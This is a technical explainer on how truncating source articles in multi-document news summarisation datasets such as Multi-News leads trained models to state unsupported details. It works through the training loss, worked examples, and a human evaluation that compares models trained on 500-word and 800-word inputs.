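# Input truncation and hallucination in multi-document news summarisation

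## What is multi-document news summarisation, and why was the source text cut?

Multi-document news summarisation is the task of writing one short text that covers what several news articles report about the same event. From the late 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to do this on thousands of sets of articles, each paired with a human-written summary. Many networks of that period could process only a few hundred words of input, so researchers cut the articles but left the summaries whole. A summary could therefore mention facts that appeared only in the text that had been cut. A network trained on such pairs might learn to state facts that are not in its input. It may do this only when its source is incomplete. The claim that it also does so with complete sources is stronger and needs separate evidence.

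### One event, several articles

*Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of three articles about the arrest in Vancouver of Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei. One article reports the date and place of the arrest. Another reports Beijing's demand that Canada and the United States explain the detention and release her. The third adds that the United States is seeking her extradition and that a bail hearing is set for Friday. The summary combines the date, the extradition request and the Chinese protest. It has to include details found in only one article without repeating what the articles share.

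A set of articles like this one, together with its summary, is called a cluster. The articles are the source, and the human-written summary is the reference summary. Researchers train a model to reproduce the reference summary and score the model's own summaries against it.

The summary of the Meng story also mentions an American investigation of Huawei over possible violations of sanctions against Iran, but none of the three excerpts printed beside it does. The full articles may well mention it, since Fabbri and colleagues print only a few sentences of each, but a reader with only the excerpts cannot tell. A model that reads a cut source is in much the same position, because it lacks the text that was removed.

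### How a model writes a summary, and how it learns to

An extractive summary consists of passages, usually whole sentences, copied from the source. An abstractive summary may use words and phrases that the source does not contain, as summaries by people usually do. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes extraction as the easier approach, because copying large chunks of text ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy. Paraphrase and generalisation require abstraction. In practice the difference is one of degree. The paper's best network could write new phrases, but it copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries.

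Models process text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. If a system splits rarer words into pieces, 500 tokens is somewhat fewer than 500 words.

Training goes through the reference summary one token at a time. At each step the model has the source and the part of the reference summary that comes before the current position, and it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. See and colleagues define the error at that step as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that the human writer actually used. For a summary of T words, the error is the average over all steps:

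loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | source, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The loss at a step is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that word 0.01. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. After training, there is no reference summary, so the model continues from the words it has already produced.

The formula does not test whether the source supports a word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this kind of training rewards a model for making the reference summary likely, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source.

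The usual way of scoring the result has a similar gap. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the overlap between a generated summary and one or more human-written references. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Researchers often report these scores on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE doesn't measure meaning, and it compares a summary only with the references, not with the source. In *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them*, Afzal, Vladika and colleagues (2023) give the example of two sentences, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other that it is not, which overlap almost completely. A good summary can also score zero. See and colleagues give a one-line example from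 a story about people-smuggling, where the editor had made the same point in other words.

### What counts as hallucination

A hallucination is anything in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment on cut news articles. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), they explained the idea to their human judges with the example of a fire. A summary that places the fire in Seattle when the article places it in Portland contradicts its source. If the summary adds that the fire broke out at 2am and the articles mention no time, that detail is unsupported.

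A hallucinated detail can be true, and the fire may really have started at 2am. Maynez and colleagues give a real example, a BBC article about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith winning his party's nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's own summary and one model's summary both date the election to 2016. The year is right, but it appears nowhere in the article, so it is still a hallucination by the definition above.

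People disagree about how much this matters. Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus, but they would accept an unsupported addition if it is true and improves the summary. However, they found that over 90% of the additions that did not come from the article were wrong, which makes the lenient view harder to defend. Dreyer and colleagues are stricter and define factuality as agreement with the source, regardless of what is true in the world. The rest of this report uses the word in that sense.

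The Goldsmith article also shows that ROUGE is poor at detecting invented details. One model wrote that a "Nigel Goldsmith", leader of the party UKIP, had become the new mayor of London. The first name, the party and the result are all wrong, yet the sentence scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above the model's average of 30.0 over 500 articles.

### The Multi-News dataset

Before 2019, collections of news clusters were too small to train a neural network on. The two that Fabbri and colleagues use for comparison hold 320 and 176 clusters, while their own dataset, Multi-News, has 56,216. The summaries come from newser.com, where professional editors write up a story and link to the articles they drew on. Fabbri and colleagues downloaded the linked articles from archived copies, with some retrieval errors that affect what the "complete" source contains.

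Each cluster has between 2 and 10 articles. Of the 44,972 training clusters, 53% have two articles and 28% have three. The articles come from varied sources, with more than 1,500 websites appearing at least five times, but 20 editors contributed to 85% of the summaries.

A cluster's articles total 2,103 words on average, and its summary averages 264 words, which is long for the field. Summaries average 56 words in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which See and colleagues used and which pairs single articles with bullet-point highlights. A long summary has room for many details, and an editor who has read all the articles in full can take details from any part of them.

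### Why models could not read everything

Most summarisation models since 2018 or so are transformers, networks that work out for each token how much weight to give to every other token. With n tokens this makes a table of n × n weights, so the memory needed grows with the square of the length. A source of 500 tokens needs 250,000 weights per table, while one of 2,000 tokens needs 4 million. According to Afzal and colleagues, the typical workaround was to keep the first 512 tokens and drop the rest. Some models also had a fixed input limit. *Entropy-based Sampling for Abstractive Multi-document Summarization in Low-resource Settings* (Mascarell, Chalumattu and Heitmann, 2023) gives a limit of 1,024 tokens for BART, a widely used transformer already trained on a large body of general text.

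Older recurrent networks read one token after another and were slow to train on long texts. See and colleagues cut their articles to 400 tokens to save time, and their main network still needed more than three days on a single graphics processor. They then found that using the first 400 tokens gave significantly higher scores on ROUGE, the measure in general use, than using the first 800. They explained such results partly by noting that news stories tend to put the most important information at the start. Judged by ROUGE, then, cutting a news article seemed to do no harm and might even help.

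### The cutting rule, step by step

With several articles there is an extra difficulty. The simplest method is to join them end to end and cut the result at the limit, but as Mascarell and colleagues point out, that can remove entire articles. Fabbri and colleagues avoided this by giving each article a share of the limit. For a cluster of S articles and a limit of 500 tokens, the rule works like this:

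1. Allot 500/S tokens to each article, counted from its beginning.
2. If an article is shorter than its share, keep all of it and divide the unused tokens among the articles that still have text left.
3. Repeat until the 500 tokens are full.
4. Join the shortened articles into one "mega-document", with a special token to mark where one article ends and the next begins.

For example, a cluster might have three articles of 120, 600 and 1,400 words (real limits may use other units, but words are simpler here). The total of 2,120 is close to the Multi-News average. With a limit of 500 words, an equal share is about 167 words per article. The shortest article has only 120, so the other two split the remaining 380 and get 190 each. With a limit of 800, an equal share is about 267, the shortest article is again included in full, and the other two get 340 each.

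| Article | Full length (words) | Kept with a 500-word limit | Kept with an 800-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Medium | 600 | 190 | 340 |
| Long | 1,400 | 190 | 340 |
| Whole cluster | 2,120 | 500 (24%) | 800 (38%) |

Joining the articles in this order and cutting at 500 words would have kept all of the short article, 380 words of the medium one and nothing of the long one. The equal shares instead keep the opening of every article. The longest article loses the most, with 86% of its text removed at the lower limit and 76% at the higher one.

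The reference summary keeps its full length when the source is cut. The average summary is 264 words, which is about an eighth of the length of the average source but more than half the length of a source cut to 500 words. The model has to produce a summary of that length, with all the detail the editor chose, from about a quarter of the text the editor had.

Fabbri and colleagues also used the shortened articles in their human evaluation. Three people compared summaries for 50 clusters, seeing only the text that the models had received. They judged, among other things, whether a summary preserved the meaning of the input, but they could not have told an invented detail from one in the part of an article that had been cut. They still easily preferred the editors' summaries to the models'.

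### Why 500 tokens?

The dataset paper briefly justifies its limit by citing related work that found no significant improvement when the input grew from 500 to 1,000 tokens. That work, *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018), measured something rather different from news summarisation.

Liu and colleagues trained models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the pages the article cites and web search results. This material was far too long for any model, so they ranked its paragraphs by relevance to the article's title and used only the start of the ranked text, trying limits from 100 to 11,000 tokens. They judged the output mainly by ROUGE-L and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of the reference text.

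The claim holds for the standard transformer. Its performance improved with length up to roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, and at 2,000 it could not learn at all. But this was a limit of that design, because there was useful information past the first 500 tokens. A simplified transformer kept improving up to 4,000 tokens, when the graphics processors ran out of their 16 gigabytes of memory. A version with a more efficient way of computing the weights kept improving up to 11,000. At that length it reached a ROUGE-L of 36.2, against 34.2 for the standard transformer at 500, and a larger version given 7,500 tokens reached 38.8.

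The ranking matters too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment the first 500 tokens were the ones judged most relevant out of everything available. When they skipped the ranking and simply took the first 500 tokens as they came, ROUGE-L fell from 34.2 to 4.0. Multi-News has no such ranking, only the openings of articles. News openings are surely much better than the unsorted beginnings of web pages, and See and colleagues' result with 400 tokens points the same way. Still, a plateau found on relevance-ranked text is weak evidence that the later paragraphs of a news story can go. (Fabbri and colleagues did also try 500 tokens picked by extractive methods, without better results.)

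Neither ROUGE-L nor perplexity measures whether the source supports a summary. Liu and colleagues had people rate grammar, coherence and overall preference, but did not count unsupported statements. They did note that their samples became more factually accurate as perplexity fell. In one sample, about the law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf, which went bankrupt in 2012, a model that read 100 tokens described the firm as still operating, with offices in several cities, while a model that read 7,000 reported the collapse. The two models also differed in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

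A limit of 500 tokens was a defensible engineering choice in 2019. It fitted the hardware, and the scores in use gave little reason to raise it. Fabbri and colleagues treated it as provisional, leaving longer inputs to future work, and the project page reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Multi-News* offers the data in both cut and uncut form. Dreyer and colleagues also cut the input when they trained BART on Multi-News, once to 500 words and once to 800. The higher limit is probably near the most that BART could take, because many words take more than one token.

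This constraint no longer applies. Mascarell and colleagues mention successors to BART that accept 4,096 or 16,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation for a model released that September, lists a limit of 1 million tokens, enough for several hundred average Multi-News clusters at once.

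## How can a correct summary teach a model to invent?

Suppose an editor reads three articles about a factory explosion and correctly writes that it killed two people, a figure reported in the twelfth paragraph of one article. Before training, researchers cut each article to its opening, which removes that paragraph. The model is then trained on a source that mentions no deaths, paired with a reference summary that includes the death toll. The editor's summary is still correct, but the shortened articles don't support the number.

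Training treats this pair like any other and makes "two" more likely after similar sources. A single pair has little effect, but the same thing happens whenever an editor has used a detail from the text that was cut. Over tens of thousands of clusters, the model gets better at supplying details that are missing from its input. Dreyer and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why people judged MN-500 less factual than MN-800. They write that with more of the source gone, the model "learns to hallucinate more".

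A model taught to invent may have learned to guess when a detail is missing, or it may have learned to invent more generally. A short derivation shows which of these follows from the training loss alone.

### The best possible model of a cut source

Divide the source into the kept text, k, and the cut text, u. Let y stand for what the editor wrote, either the whole summary or one word of it. The derivation needs three probabilities:

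- p(u | k) is the probability that the missing part is u when the kept part is k. Many different continuations could follow the same openings.
- p(y | k, u) is the probability that an editor who has read everything writes y.
- q(y | k) is the probability that the model gives to y. It does not depend on u, because the model never reads the cut text.

Writing Σ(u) for a sum over every possible u, and Σ(y) for a sum over every possible y, the average loss for a given kept text is:

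average loss = −Σ(u) p(u | k) × Σ(y) p(y | k, u) × log q(y | k)

The logarithm is the same for every u, so the sum over u can come first. It gives the probability that an editor writes y after these openings, whatever the rest of the articles contained:

p(y | k) = Σ(u) p(u | k) × p(y | k, u)

average loss = −Σ(y) p(y | k) × log q(y | k)

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) splits this loss into two parts. One is the entropy of p(y | k), which measures how spread out the editors' choices are, and no change to the model can reduce it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the editors'. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly, so the loss is lowest when q(y | k) = p(y | k). The best achievable model therefore predicts an average over everything the missing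 text might have said, weighted by probability.

(If y is a single word, k has to include the earlier words of the summary as well, since the model has those too. This matters further on.)

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, reached the same result for a different reason. They often train the program on an expert that has extra information, such as a full map of a building that the program will see only through a camera. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a program trained with this kind of loss learns to average the expert's choices over whatever the program cannot see, which they call policy averaging. An editor with the full articles is likewise an expert with more information than a summarisation model that sees only part of them.

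The averaging is harmless when, given what the learner sees, the hidden information does not affect the expert's action. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state this as a sufficient condition for perfect imitation. If two situations look identical to the learner but lead the expert to act differently, and they occur with any regularity, the loss cannot reach its usual minimum. In summarisation, only statements that depend on the missing text cause this problem. A statement the editor could have written from the kept text alone is harmless, even if the cut removed 80% of the source.

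*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) studies a language model that learns from a teacher, which is a copy of the model that has also read a worked solution. The paper shows that the unavoidable extra loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the hidden solution, meaning the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a cut source, the equivalent quantity is how much reading the missing text u would have helped to predict the summary y.

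### A constructed example

Suppose the death toll from the factory explosion appears only in the cut text, and the kept text contains no clue to it. Suppose also that among training clusters with similar openings, the toll is 3 in half of cases, 2 in 30% and 5 in 20% (these figures are invented). Every summary is correct and states the toll.

Each possible u contains one of the three numbers, and an editor who has read it writes that number. So p(y | k, u) is 1 for the right toll and 0 for the others, and the average gives:

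p("3" | k) = 0.5, p("2" | k) = 0.3, p("5" | k) = 0.2

The entropy is 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 1.49 bits. (With natural logarithms, which give 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, it is 1.03.) No model that reads only the kept text can have a lower average loss on this word. An ideal model with the full articles could reduce the loss to zero, so truncation accounts for all 1.49 bits here. The table compares the best model with some others.

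| Probability given to "3", "2" and "5" | Average loss on the word (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 |
| One third each | 1.58 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3.34 |
| 1% each, with 97% on other words | 6.64 |

The model in the last row is the least likely to name a number, and it has by far the highest loss. Kang and Hashimoto note more generally that this loss forces a model to give some probability to every reference that might occur, including those that the source does not support. The loss is infinite if a model gives a reference zero probability.

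The model still has to turn its probabilities into text. If it always picks the likeliest word, it writes "3" for every explosion of this kind and is right half the time. If it instead draws words at random according to their probabilities, it is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Either way, the number is unsupported because the input doesn't contain it.

This model's predictions are still well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a toll a probability of 30%, the toll is right in 30% of cases. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that good prediction and good writing are different aims. Their example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences of this sort will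 nearly always write something false. People use summarisers to write, although training optimises them for prediction.

Their main theorem covers a model that has no source and generates facts it could only know from its training data, so the theorem does not prove that a summariser must hallucinate. But the idea of an arbitrary fact, one that no rule or pattern would let anyone work out, also applies to cut sources. The death toll of a new explosion is arbitrary. If the cut removed a sentence placing Vancouver in Canada, which is not an arbitrary fact, a model could safely restore it from general knowledge.

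### One guess leads to another

One wrong number in a summary may lead the model to make further errors. *Shaking the foundations*, by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), explains why with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's games, without being told where the prize was, opens each box half the time, which is the averaging described above. But if the model then has to predict what is in the box it has opened, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the opened box contained the prize in every recorded game. It treats its own guess as an expert's choice, and therefore as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and extend the argument to language models.

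In the explosion example, suppose that accidents with three deaths usually injured about a dozen people and accidents with five deaths about forty. At the start of the sentence, the model has no basis for choosing between three deaths and five. Once it has written "3", that word is part of its input, and about a dozen injured becomes the more likely continuation. The summary's two figures fit together well, but nothing in the kept text supports either one.

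Ortega and colleagues also note that drawing a word from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to drawing a value for the hidden information and then doing what the expert would have done with it. Together with self-delusion, this means that a well-trained model given a cut source behaves roughly as though it had made up an ending for the articles and then summarised that ending faithfully.

The wording will sound as sure as an editor's, because the editors had read the articles and had no reason to hedge. A model taught by a better-informed one "learns the teacher's certainty without possessing the teacher's evidence", according to *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026). That paper studies a different training loss, which pushes the model's probabilities towards a single answer. With the loss used for summarisation, the ideal probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the uncertainty is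 lost only when the model picks a word. In principle, someone with access to the probabilities could still see which words were guesses.

### Why the model does not leave the toll out

A careful person who hadn't seen the death toll would leave it out of the summary. The model could do the same, but whether it starts a sentence about deaths depends on how often the reference summaries it was trained on include one.

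Now suppose that only 95% of references for such explosions state a death toll. When the summary can either report the deaths or move on, the best model gives 95% probability to reporting them, and its average loss on that choice is 0.29 bits. A cautious model that gave 95% to moving on would average 4.11 bits, so training would quickly remove the caution. A model that picks the likeliest word at each step will then write "The explosion killed" whenever more than half of the references state a toll, and only afterwards choose between "3", "2" and "5", however poor its chances of getting the number right.

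A model is even less likely to admit ignorance openly. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a model will rarely break off to say it has no idea if its training texts contain no such retractions. News editors do not publish them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. This model makes no errors but fails completely at what it is trained to do, which is match the distribution of the training text.

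Weihs and colleagues give an example in which an agent that imitates an expert fails to learn a cautious choice that would clearly earn it more. The agent faces four doors. The first gives a sure reward of 1, but opens with a code that the agent would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. An agent that copies the expert learns to open one of those three doors at random, for an average reward of about −0.67. It never learns to use the first door, because the expert never needs it. Similarly, leaving out the death toll is the sensible choice for someone who hasn't read the articles, but the training data come from people who have read them.

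The usual scores do not correct this. Most benchmarks for language models count an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ROUGE has a similar bias. If the reference states a toll, a sentence with the wrong number still earns credit for its other words, while leaving the sentence out earns none.

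Kang and Hashimoto found a real case of the same kind in Gigaword, a collection of news texts and headlines. The text they quote is about a new Microsoft operating system and gives no date, but the headline adds that it becomes available on "Thursday". They write that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here must also frequently invent dates for other articles. They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% required facts that were not in the text. A standard language model had an average loss of 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the ones that followed from the text. The derivation predicts a difference in this direction, but missing information may not explain all of it, because headlines with extra facts may also be longer or more oddly phrased.

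### Facts that more than one article reports

Cutting a fact from one article in a cluster does no harm if another article still has it in the part that is kept. Suppose every article reports a certain fact, and truncation removes it from each with a probability of 60%. If the removals were independent, the chance of losing the fact entirely would be 60% with one article, 36% with two and 22% with three. In practice the chance falls more slowly, because reporters tend to put the same things first and the same things last, so the removals are not independent.

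Repetition can also help when the kept text doesn't state the missing fact. If a kept sentence elsewhere in the cluster rules out five deaths, the remaining probabilities become 62.5% for "3" and 37.5% for "2". The lowest possible loss drops from 1.49 to 0.95 bits, and the likeliest guess is wrong 37.5% of the time instead of half. In the derivation, this corresponds to a narrower p(u | k).

The details lost entirely to truncation are therefore mostly secondary. The example uses a death toll because the arithmetic is easy to follow, but death tolls are probably among the safer facts in real news, as they usually appear at the top of every article. *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?* (Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with three texts on global warming. All three mention the melting Arctic ice. Only one mentions the threat to indigenous peoples,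 and only one mentions rising sea levels, but the summary includes both.

The same paper reports figures for nine Multi-News clusters of four articles each, in which people had matched every statement in the summary to the sources. The single best article covered 70% of the statements, and the best two covered 95%. An article can cover 70% of a summary because it repeats what the others report or because it is the only one with the details, so these figures don't establish heavy repetition. About 30% of the statements were missing from the best article, so at least that share did not appear in all four. If the article with the most detail is also the longest, the equal-shares rule removes more of it than of any other. Nine clusters are too few to settle how much protection repetition gives, and most Multi-News clusters have only two or three articles.

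### Guessing under a cut source is not carry-over

The discussion so far covers a model whose source lacks the fact. Carry-over is the claim that a model trained on truncated sources also invents facts when given a complete source, but the derivation suggests that it would not.

The best model's prediction depends on k. In some training clusters, the toll is above the cut. If the kept text reports five deaths, the editor writes "5" for nearly every possible continuation, so the average puts nearly all the probability on "5", with a little left over because a later article in the cluster might report a higher toll. The same ideal learner copies the number when it is in the kept text and guesses when it is not. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) illustrates the contrast with a birth month. A model that reads a source listing the month puts its probability on that month, while a model without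 the source spreads it over all twelve.

Weihs and colleagues give a simple example. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. The expert it is trained to imitate sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal. The agent steps left or right at random until it is close enough to one end to see whether the goal is there, then heads straight for the goal. Even after long training on an expert that sees farther, the agent still uses what it can see.

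The training loss also discourages carry-over. In the explosion example, a model that ignores a visible toll and guesses has an average loss of at least 1.49 bits on that word, while a model that copies the toll has a loss of almost zero. If the toll is visible in half of the clusters, learning to look for it lowers the average loss across all clusters by about 0.74 bits. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate about a source it has been given, because each statement can be checked against the source and discarded if it fails.

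To explain carry-over about facts that are in the source, we must therefore also assume that real models learn imperfectly, applying what they learned from sources without the fact to sources that contain it. This is plausible because finding a number among several hundred words is harder than learning which numbers are common, and each truncated source gives the model one less chance to practise finding it. A model might learn a compromise that it uses for all sources.

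Such a compromise could be hard to notice. Suppose a complete source reports five deaths, and the model gives 60% of its probability to the number in the source and divides the other 40% according to the old pattern of 50% for "3", 30% for "2" and 20% for "5". Then "5" gets 68%, "3" gets 20% and "2" gets 12%. A model that always picks the most likely word writes the correct toll, just as it would without the old habit. In this case, the habit would show only if the model sampled its words at random. If only 20% goes to the number in the source, "3" gets 40% and "5" gets 36%, so a model that picks the most likely word writes "3" even though the source reports five deaths.

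Even an ideal learner might invent from a complete source in two situations. The first is when the complete articles do not report the death toll. A model trained on truncated sources was often given articles without a toll, and guessing was the right choice because the editor's summary usually gave one. If nothing distinguishes a source that never contained the toll from one that lost it, the model will guess here too. Often, though, there are clues. An article cut at a fixed number of words tends to stop mid-sentence, and a cluster shorter than the limit must be complete. An ideal learner would use these clues, but whether BART does is an empirical question.

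The derivation describes the best predictions for the kinds of input that occur in training. If a model is trained only on 500-word inputs, the loss doesn't constrain what it does with 2,000-word sources. It may or may not copy from the longer text as well as it does from shorter text. If it does worse, the reason could be the unfamiliar length rather than a learned habit of inventing.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless state in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* that a model trained on split documents is more likely to ignore the relevant context "even when it is provided". They support this with a toy model that treats complete sequences as if they were cut.

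## Do models trained on more heavily cut articles invent more?

If a model learns to guess at missing details, cutting its sources more heavily should make it guess more. Dreyer and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained two models on the same clusters and reference summaries, but cut the articles to 500 words for one and 800 for the other. Human judges found 66.5% of the 500-word model's sentences factual, against 73.5% of the 800-word model's.

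A team at Amazon posted the study in 2021 as *Analyzing the Abstractiveness-Factuality Tradeoff With Nonlinear Abstractiveness Constraints* and published it in 2023 with four times as many judgements for each model. The figures below come from the published version unless otherwise dated. The team mainly wanted to know how factuality changes as a summary moves away from the wording of its source, and truncation was a side issue.

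### Two models that differ in the cut

Both models are copies of BART-large, which has about 406 million parameters. Dreyer and colleagues started from a version already trained to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles and trained it for five passes through the Multi-News training clusters, which took about two and a half hours on four graphics processors. They cut the articles by the equal-shares rule, to 500 words per cluster for MN-500 and 800 for MN-800. (The notes accompanying their data give these limits in tokens, which would make the sources slightly shorter.) The cuts kept about 24% of an average cluster for MN-500 and about 38% for MN-800. They did not shorten the reference summaries.

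Each model then summarised test clusters cut to its own training length. MN-500 was therefore at a disadvantage in both training and testing, because its sources were shorter. The comparison measures the effect of cutting at 500 words instead of 800 in a whole summarisation system, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of a shorter source at test time. It also can't show carry-over, because neither model summarised complete sources, except for clusters short enough to fit under its limit.

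### Did the cut remove anything the editors used?

The extra 300 words would matter only if the editors had taken something from them. One way to check is to measure how much wording the reference summaries share with each version of the source. Dreyer and colleagues' score for this is MINT, the "metric for lexical independence of generated text".

MINT combines five measures of overlap. Four of them, p₁ to p₄, are the shares of the summary's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the source. The fifth, lcsr, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the summary. MINT is one minus the harmonic mean of the five:

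MINT = 1 − 5 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ + 1/lcsr)

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest terms, so a summary gets a low MINT score only if it shares long phrases with the source as well as single words. A summary made of sentences copied in their original order scores 0%.

For example, suppose an article says "The explosion killed two workers and injured fourteen others on Monday", and the editor writes "The blast killed two workers and injured fourteen others". Suppose also that the article is cut just after "and".

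| Part of the editor's sentence found in the source | Uncut source | Source cut after "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Word pairs | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Triples | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Runs of four words | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Longest series in the same order | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| MINT | 23% | 68% |

(Dreyer and colleagues also smooth the counts, so that the score still works when no run of four words matches. Their program would give somewhat different numbers here.)

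The editor's sentence is the same in both columns, but it seems much more abstractive in the second because the cut removed source text whose words the editor had reused.

Multi-News showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The test set's reference summaries had a MINT score of 72.8% against the 800-word sources and 78.2% against the 500-word sources. Since the summaries were identical, the whole difference of 5.4 points comes from the text that only the 800-word sources include.

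MINT measures wording, though, and a longer text will share more stock phrases with any summary of the same event. A fact can also be cut from one article but remain in another in different words. The two scores are good evidence that the heavier cut removed text the editors had drawn on, but they don't measure how many statements lost their support.

### How people judged the summaries

Word overlap can't establish whether a sentence is factual, so Dreyer and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They used the first 600 clusters of the test set for both models and picked one sentence at random from each summary, with longer sentences proportionally more likely to be chosen. The percentages therefore describe the share of summary text in factual sentences, and if one sentence out of eight in a summary was not factual, the sample would usually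 miss it.

The worker saw the chosen sentence in blue, with the rest of the summary in grey for context, and decided whether the articles supported it. Contradictions and unsupported additions both counted as failures. Workers who failed a sentence had to explain why in a few words.

Dreyer and colleagues reproduce a generated Multi-News summary that contains both kinds of error. The source article describes Bob Barker's return to the American game show *The Price Is Right* for one edition on April 1. Barker handled the first game and then handed over to the regular host, Drew Carey, "who finished up". The summary says that Carey finished the show's "final episode", which misrepresents text that the model had. It also says that the episode aired on ABC at 8 p.m., although the article sentences printed beside it give neither a channel nor a time. (The programme is a daytime show on CBS.) The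 channel and time look more like guesses. The workers could only answer yes or no, so the percentages combine the two kinds of error.

Workers saw only the nine source sentences that a program had rated closest in meaning to the blue one, with dots in place of the rest. This made the task manageable, but a worker could wrongly fail a sentence if its support was not among the nine. Such mistakes probably do not explain MN-500's lower score. At the average sentence length in Multi-News, 500 words is about 20 sentences and 800 words is about 31. If the nine sentences came from the text given to each model, workers saw nearly half of MN-500's source but less than a third of MN-800's, so missing evidence should have lowered MN-800's score more.

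Mechanical Turk workers are untrained and paid by the task, so some will rush. Dreyer and colleagues admitted only people from English-speaking countries who had completed at least 100 tasks, with an acceptance rate of 95% or more. These people then took a test of three sample judgements and had to get two right, with a reasonable explanation for any sentence they marked as failing. Only about 15% of those who started the test passed. The researchers later mixed in tasks with known answers, and automatically removed and replaced workers who were too fast, wrong too often or too brief in their explanations.

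Three workers judged each sentence, and the researchers combined their answers using a program called MACE. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it for cases where some annotators answer carelessly to earn more (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*). MACE uses the pattern of answers to estimate which annotators are trustworthy, and predicts the correct answer on that basis. One reliable worker can therefore outweigh two careless ones, which a majority vote would not allow.

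Dreyer and colleagues also compared the workers' judgements with those of professional editors and found a correlation of 0.88. When they repeated a round of judging, the two rounds gave 91.2% and 92.0%. The 91.2% is BART's score on CNN/Daily Mail, where the summaries stay close to the articles and are probably easier to check than those in Multi-News. Even with a high correlation, the workers could have been stricter or more lenient than the editors overall, but such a bias would affect both models and largely cancel out of the difference between their scores.

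Random mistakes by the workers would make the gap look smaller than it is. If they misjudged 10% of factual sentences and 10% of non-factual ones, a true gap of 8.75 points would appear as 7.

### A gap of seven points

The table gives the results under normal decoding, meaning that the models wrote without any added pressure to copy more or less.

| | MN-500 | MN-800 |
|---|---|---|
| Source length in training and testing | 500 words | 800 words |
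| MINT of the reference summaries | 78.2% | 72.8% |
| Factual sentences, according to the judges | 66.5% (399 of 600) | 73.5% (441 of 600) |
| ROUGE-L | 45.5 | 45.8 |

MN-500 produced 201 failing sentences and MN-800 produced 159, so the heavier truncation came with about a quarter more failures. But MN-800 still failed more than a quarter of the time, and it was also trained on sources missing most of the articles. No third model was trained on complete clusters, so it is unclear how many failures would remain without truncation.

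A different 600 clusters, or a different choice of sentences, would have given somewhat different percentages. For a proportion p among n sentences, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 1.93 points for MN-500 and 1.80 for MN-800. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1.93² + 1.80²) ≈ 2.6 points

The seven-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. Two equally factual models would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 12 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, although its size remains uncertain.

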